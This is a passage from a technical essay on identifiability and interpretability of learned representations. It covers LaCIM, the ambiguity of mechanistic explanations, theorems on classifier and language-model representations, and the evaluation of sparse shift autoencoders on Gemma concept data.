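| All variances change by the same multiple | Rotations remain possible, so the MCC should vary between runs |
| Only the means of Gaussian factors change | Rotations remain possible, but R² should stay high if there are enough domains |
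| One domain has its own mixing function | Learned factors absorb the difference, and that domain's prior is distorted |
| The noise grows with the brightness of the picture | No guarantee, even with unlimited data |
| Labels never contain errors | S may include some of the background without loss of accuracy |

If recovery is just as good when the theory does not guarantee it, something else must explain the success, such as the architecture or the starting values. For example, in the previous section's simulations of latent additive noise models, recovery succeeded although no causal influence stopped in any domain.

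With real data the true factors are unknown, but runs from different random starting values can be compared with each other. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) does this by calculating the MCC between pairs of runs. If runs with equally high ELBOs differ by more than the theorem allows, at least one of them has the wrong factors. Runs can also agree because they share a bias. Agreement is therefore more convincing if the runs use different architectures and separate sets of domains, each with enough domains for the theorem to apply, and still give matching factors for the same new pictures.

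One can test whether a held-out domain shares f with the training domains by keeping the trained decoder fixed and fitting only a new prior and encoder to part of the held-out domain's data. If it does share f, the ELBO on the rest of that data should be nearly as high as when the decoder is refitted too. A large gap would suggest that f is different in the new domain, for example because a tinted lens has changed how scenes become pictures.

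When the goal is prediction, all settings should be chosen without using the test domain, for instance by holding out each training domain in turn. Repeated runs on one test domain measure only the randomness of training. Showing that a method works on new domains in general requires testing it on several, and each result in the LaCIM table comes from a single test domain.

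## What recovered factors say about a learned representation

Even if a model passes such tests and its factors match the true ones up to the ambiguity the theorem allows, someone still has to interpret the factors, for instance by claiming that the third number in a photograph's representation measures the amount of snow. The equivalence class determines how much of that claim the theorem supports.

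### From equivalence classes to claims

| Recovery | A claim it supports | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Component-wise | Coordinate 3 depends on one true factor and on nothing else | Coordinate 3 is snow, and a higher value means more of it |
| Block | With the animal held fixed, a new background leaves the animal group unchanged | The first coordinate of the animal group is fur length |
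| Linear mixing of the statistics | Some weighted sum of the learned statistics gives the amount of snow | Coordinate 3 correlates with snow, so changing it changes only the snow |

Component-wise recovery does not determine a factor's name, sign or scale. The snow coordinate may rise with the amount of snow in one training run and fall with it in the next. Unless the theorem limits the ambiguity to scale and shift, equal steps in the coordinate need not mean equal changes in the amount of snow, so going from 1 to 2 may add a dusting and going from 2 to 3 may add half a metre.

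Naming the factors therefore takes labelled examples. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) divides the task into matching learned coordinates to concepts and fitting a separate regression for each concept. A few labels may be enough. Suppose there are ten coordinates and we know the snow depth in five photographs. Without noise, the coordinate for snow depth puts the photographs in order of depth or in reverse order. A coordinate unrelated to snow does this by chance one time in 60, so the chance that at least one of the nine wrong coordinates does it is about 14%. With eight photographs, that chance falls below 0.1%.

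Block recovery concerns how learned coordinates respond to interventions. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes a measure of how far the distribution of a learned coordinate moves when the background is deliberately changed and the animal is held fixed. The measure takes the largest change over all backgrounds and averages it over animals. If the result is zero for the animal group, that group is separate from the background. Even then, the context group may change with the animal, and the two groups may be correlated.

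Under linear mixing, subspaces have a fixed meaning but single coordinates do not. Suppose the animal's size z₁ and the snow depth z₂ each have their own value as their only statistic, and a fit gives ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + z₂. Then z₂ = ẑ₂ − ẑ₁, so the weights that measure snow are (−1, 1), but deeper snow moves the representation in the direction (0, 1). Moving the representation by (−1, 1) to add snow would add two units of snow and shrink the animal by one. Angles are also unreliable. Size and snow move this representation in directions 45 degrees apart, but in another fit from the same class, with ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₂, the directions are perpendicular.

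### LaCIM's pictures of its own factors

Sun and colleagues present two kinds of picture as evidence that LaCIM's factors are interpretable. For Colored MNIST, they change either S or Z while keeping the other fixed, and show the images the decoder generates. Changing S gradually turns a 0 into a 7, and changing Z turns red into green. They also report that one dimension of S adds the dash across a handwritten 7, another removes the left side of the 0, and the dimensions of Z control properties such as colour and stroke width.

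In the 2020 version of the paper, Sun and colleagues called the pictures a "side proof" of interpretability and wrote that the interpolation can "verify" the separation of S and Z. In the published version, they more cautiously claim that S and Z correspond to features of the digit and the colour.

The interpolation shows that, from these starting images, S changes the digit without visibly changing its colour. But a few rows of images cannot rule out that colour depends on S as well as z. Suppose the decoder draws a digit in red whenever z + 0.3s is negative and in green otherwise. Moving s from −1.5 to 1.5 then leaves the digit red when z = −2, but turns it from red to green when z = 0.

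The images also cover only two of the ten digits, so they don't show how S represents the others. The claims about single dimensions of S go beyond the theory, because the exact result for two classes allows S only one dimension. Colored MNIST would allow a more direct test, since a program added the colours. One could recolour each test digit, infer S again, and compare how much S changes with how much it differs between digits.

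For the NICO photographs, Sun and colleagues use gradient maps, which mark the pixels where a small change most affects a chosen output. The map for the dimension of S that correlates most with the label concentrates on the animal, while the map for an ordinary classifier also includes background. But according to the 2020 version, the classifier's map shows the gradient of its class score, while LaCIM's shows the gradient of only that one dimension. Other dimensions of S could respond to the background without appearing in the figure.

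Gradient maps also depend on the encoder's values off the surface formed by noise-free pictures. The identifiability theorem determines the factors only on that surface, and changing one pixel usually leads off it. Suppose there is one factor z and two pixels, with f(z) = (3z, 4z). The formulas x₁/3, x₂/4 and (3x₁ + 4x₂)/25 all return the correct z for every noise-free picture, but the first formula's gradient map marks only the first pixel and the second's marks only the second. With equal noise in both pixels, the third formula is the most accurate, so a well-trained encoder should approach it.

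When there is noise, even a correct encoder may rely on the background. In the earlier two-pixel example, the best estimate of the animal factor was 0.26x₁ + 0.59x₂, so its gradient is larger for the background pixel x₂. Checking whether a map marks the grass or only the animal is therefore not enough to establish whether recovery succeeded.

Even a map that marks the right region does not show which feature of that region a prediction depends on. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a red sports car that a classifier labels "positive". A map of the important pixels does not show whether the prediction depends on the car, its colour or its sportiness. Similarly, a map that marks a dog's body does not show whether the prediction depends on the dog's shape, fur or size.

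### Whether interpretation needs a unique answer

Suppose two training runs fit the photographs equally well, but the first coordinate represents the animal in one run and an even blend of animal and background in the other, as with the rotated Gaussian factors. The coordinate in the first run represents the animal only because of the network's random starting values, so interpreting it gives no information about how photographs arise. This is the main argument for requiring identifiability before interpreting a representation.

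The argument is strongest when the aim is to learn about the world. Someone who wants to know how one network works can accept that another training run would have produced a different one. But even a single network may have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network by finding a simpler algorithm in its internal computations.

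Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search thoroughly. They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its output by themselves, and found 85 perfect ones. The activity in each circuit was consistent with an average of 536 different assignments of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

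Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of explanations found by the first method from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since circuits that differ by a single connection count separately, and so does the same algorithm found in two locations. But two different algorithms matched one network perfectly. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

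The only noise in these experiments is Gaussian noise added to the network's inputs, and there are no domains or latent factors with exponential-family distributions. The ambiguity comes from the criteria for a good explanation, and more training data would not remove it from an already trained network.

Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour or allows someone to control it, and several explanations can meet that standard. They compare this with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison works for explanations that agree in every case of interest, but less well for explanations that agree on the available data and disagree about a new intervention. The two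 fits to the photographs would disagree in this way if someone changed their first coordinate.

Identifiability is not sufficient for interpretation either. The guarantee holds only if the assumed generative model is true, so even a unique best fit may have the wrong factors. The iVAE theorem also covers only models trained to reproduce the distribution of the data in each domain, so it does not apply to the internal coordinates of an ordinary classifier of cats and dogs. Even a correctly recovered factor may mean little to the person who has to use it.

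### True factors and human concepts

The height of the sun might be a true factor behind the photographs, because it changes shadows, brightness and the colour of snow together, but a viewer may have no single word for this combination. Conversely, "wintry" is an ordinary concept but may combine snow, low light and bare trees, which are separate factors in the model. In that case, even perfect component-wise recovery would not give "wintry" its own coordinate.

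Marconato and colleagues define interpretability relative to a particular person. Their example is a doctor who may need the concept "intraepithelial" to understand a prediction, while the word means nothing to a patient. Marconato and colleagues use "alignment" for the required match between the learned representation and the person's vocabulary. They show that alignment is strictly stronger than disentanglement, in which each learned coordinate contains information about at most one true factor. Training on human labels for the concepts does not guarantee alignment, because information about one concept can leak into the coordinate for another. A coordinate trained to predict "snow" might also contain information about which animal is present, and testing how accurately it predicts snow may not reveal this.

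*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) tries to recover concepts directly. It assumes that each observation is x = f(z), where z is the vector of latent factors and there is no observation noise. It defines a concept by a linear map A of the factors and aims to learn the value Af⁻¹(x) for each x, which is a more modest goal than recovering all of f. "Wintry" could be one weighted sum of the factors, and "small dark red objects" would use two sums, one for colour and one for size. The data sets serve as the domains, and they are conditional on concepts, for example photographs selected for showing snow.

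### Networks that predict instead of generating

Classifiers and language models have an identifiability theory of their own. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models of the form

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y))

Here x is an input, such as a photograph or the beginning of a sentence, and y is a label or the next token, a word or part of a word. Unlike in the rest of the theory, f(x) is the network's representation of the input and not a mixing function. The vector g(y) belongs to the label. Taking one label y₀ as a reference and subtracting gives

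log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)]

Here labels play the role of domains. Each label other than the reference gives one linear equation for f(x), as each domain did for the statistics T(z). If f(x) has M dimensions and M labels besides the reference have linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀), the predictions determine f(x) up to an invertible linear transformation. A language model has enough labels for this. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens, and its representations have roughly a thousand dimensions.

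The theorem compares two networks. If they make identical predictions, their representations agree in the linear sense, whether or not either representation corresponds to anything in the world. The theorem involves no additive noise. Its formula for p(y | x) is an exponential family over the labels, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of hidden factors, because no hidden factors appear in it.

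Real networks never make exactly identical predictions, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar representations. Unlikely labels hardly affect the usual measures of fit but strongly affect the representation. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, one model assigns "truck" a probability of one in a million and "ship" one in a billion, while another model swaps these two values. The swap adds only about 0.000007 to the KL divergence between the predictions, but it changes the log-ratio of truck to ship from 6.9 to −6.9, and the representation is a linear function of such log-ratios.

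Their proof builds two networks that cluster the same inputs but arrange the clusters differently, then makes both networks' predictions increasingly confident. In one series of constructed examples, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, stayed at about 0.001. Two networks can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the best possible loss even though no linear transformation relates their representations.

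Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the canonical correlation between the two representations was only 0.55. This shows that equal performance does not imply similar representations. However, the two networks were not close in the sense of the theorem, because the KL divergence between their predictions was above 1.1. Two dimensions are very few for ten classes, which may make such rearrangements more likely.

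A different distance between predictions does guarantee similar representations when it is small enough. It compares how log-probabilities vary across inputs and labels, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. This bound is informative only below 1, so ε must be less than 1/(2M), or 0.0005 for 1,000 dimensions. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, too far for the bound to apply usefully. In a synthetic task, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations. All these results concern a network's final layer, because comparable theorems for earlier layers do not yet exist.

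### Concepts behind the next token

To connect such a representation to hidden factors, one has to assume how they produce text. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a text expresses a combination c of discrete concepts, such as topic, language and sentiment, which may influence one another in any way. The context x and the next token y are related only through these concepts:

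p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

Several contexts may express the same concepts, and the text need not reveal every concept. There is no additive noise, and the concepts need not follow an exponential family. As in the work of Nielsen and colleagues, the diversity condition applies to the vectors of output tokens, and the contexts do not serve as domains.

The main result is that a language model trained to predict the next token has the representation

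f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

where the brackets contain one entry for every possible combination of concepts. The representation would thus be a linear function of the log-probabilities that an ideal reader assigns to the concepts after reading the context. This would explain why adding a fixed vector to a representation can change one concept, and why a linear classifier, or probe, can often detect a concept.

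But the matrix A need not be invertible, and it cannot be when there are many concepts. With 27 binary concepts there are 134 million combinations, while a language model's representation has a few thousand dimensions. The result therefore shows which quantities the representation combines, but does not guarantee that all of them can be recovered from it. This is weaker than the linear class in the table above.

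The approximation also depends on conditions that real text is unlikely to meet. One of them requires that exchanging one reference token for another changes log p(c | x, y) by at most δ, for every combination of concepts, and the approximation becomes accurate as δ approaches zero. By Bayes' rule,

log p(y | x) = log p(y | c) + log p(c | x) − log p(c | x, y)

for every c. Subtracting the same equation for the reference token y₀ removes log p(c | x). The log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities then differs by at most δ from a number that does not depend on the context, and so by at most 2δ between any two contexts.

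If "dog" is ten times as likely as "cat" after one sentence and a tenth as likely after another, the log-ratio changes by 4.6, so δ must be at least 2.3. As δ approaches zero, the context stops affecting the odds between the reference tokens. Those odds determine the representation, so with fixed token vectors the representation stops changing too. We can therefore learn little about a working language model from the theorem's limiting case. Restricting the condition to concepts that are plausible in the context would avoid the problem, but the theorem's error term includes all combinations.

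The evidence for the linear relation is mostly experimental. Liu and colleagues used 27 contrasts from work by Park and colleagues, each changing one binary concept. For each contrast, they calculated the difference between the two representations and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. In models from the Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek families, each probe aligned closely with its own difference vector and hardly at all with the others.

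This agrees with the theory but is not a strict test of it. Each probe and its difference vector came from the same contrasts, so some alignment is expected. Weak alignment between different concepts is also unsurprising, because two random directions in 4,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.016. Liu and colleagues also scaled all vectors to length 1, and with that scaling, linear mixing does not predict perfect alignment. In the example with ẑ₂ = z₁ + z₂, the snow probe (−1, 1) and the snow direction (0, 1) would have a cosine of 0.71.

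The same contrasts can test sparse autoencoders, which describe each internal state of a language model as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, but training for accurate reconstruction with few features does not by itself guarantee this. For each of the 27 probes, Liu and colleagues looked for the feature that best matched the probe's estimated probabilities. The average correlation was below 0.8 for all four kinds of autoencoder that they trained on Pythia models. Their own variant, which also encourages the features to have a low-rank structure, scored highest. Errors in the probes also affect these scores, since the features are judged against the probes' estimates.

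### Pairs of texts that differ in several concepts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* obtains a stronger guarantee by analysing differences between texts. For example, the descriptions "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts and share two. Without labels for which concepts changed, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) receives the difference between the two representations and describes it as a combination of as few concept changes as possible.

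The theory assumes that the language model represents concepts linearly, so each difference is Aδ, where δ lists the changes in the concepts. Accurate reconstruction alone then recovers δ up to an invertible linear transformation. This is not enough for steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to change its output. Each learned vector could still blend several concepts, and adding it would change all of them.

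Requiring the shifts to be sparse removes the blending. Suppose half the pairs differ only in language and half only in gender, so that each shift δ has one nonzero entry. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees gives each δ two nonzero entries. The rotated version reconstructs the differences equally well, but the sparsity constraint rules it out. In general, an invertible linear transformation makes the shifts less sparse on average unless it only reorders and rescales the concepts.

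This requires the pairs to be diverse. For every concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed must together include changes in all the other concepts. The condition would fail if the language changed in every pair. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. The pairs serve a similar purpose to domains, although the learner has no labels for the kinds of change. The theory uses neither additive noise nor exponential families.

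The table shows the mean correlation coefficient for representations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. GemmaScope is a published collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders for Gemma models. Of the three methods, only the linear probe was trained on concept labels.

| Data | SSAE | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the language changes | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Only the gender changes | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
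| Two concepts, which may change together | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (true and false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (gender and profession) | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The SSAE's advantage is clearest when the two concepts are correlated, as the theory would suggest. The first two rows are weak tests of separation because only one concept changes. On the last four data sets, which were not built to satisfy the theory, the advantage is smaller, and for refusal it is well within the spread between runs. The probe's higher scores there suggest that the representations contain more linear information about the concepts than the SSAE recovered.

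In steering tests, SSAE vectors generally moved representations closer to their targets than vectors from the other methods did. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words for occupations, also worked on words for household objects. However, the theory assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many dimensions as there are changing concepts. Making it larger substantially lowered the correlation with the true concepts but made steering more accurate. Successful steering is therefore not reliable evidence that each learned dimension corresponds to one concept.
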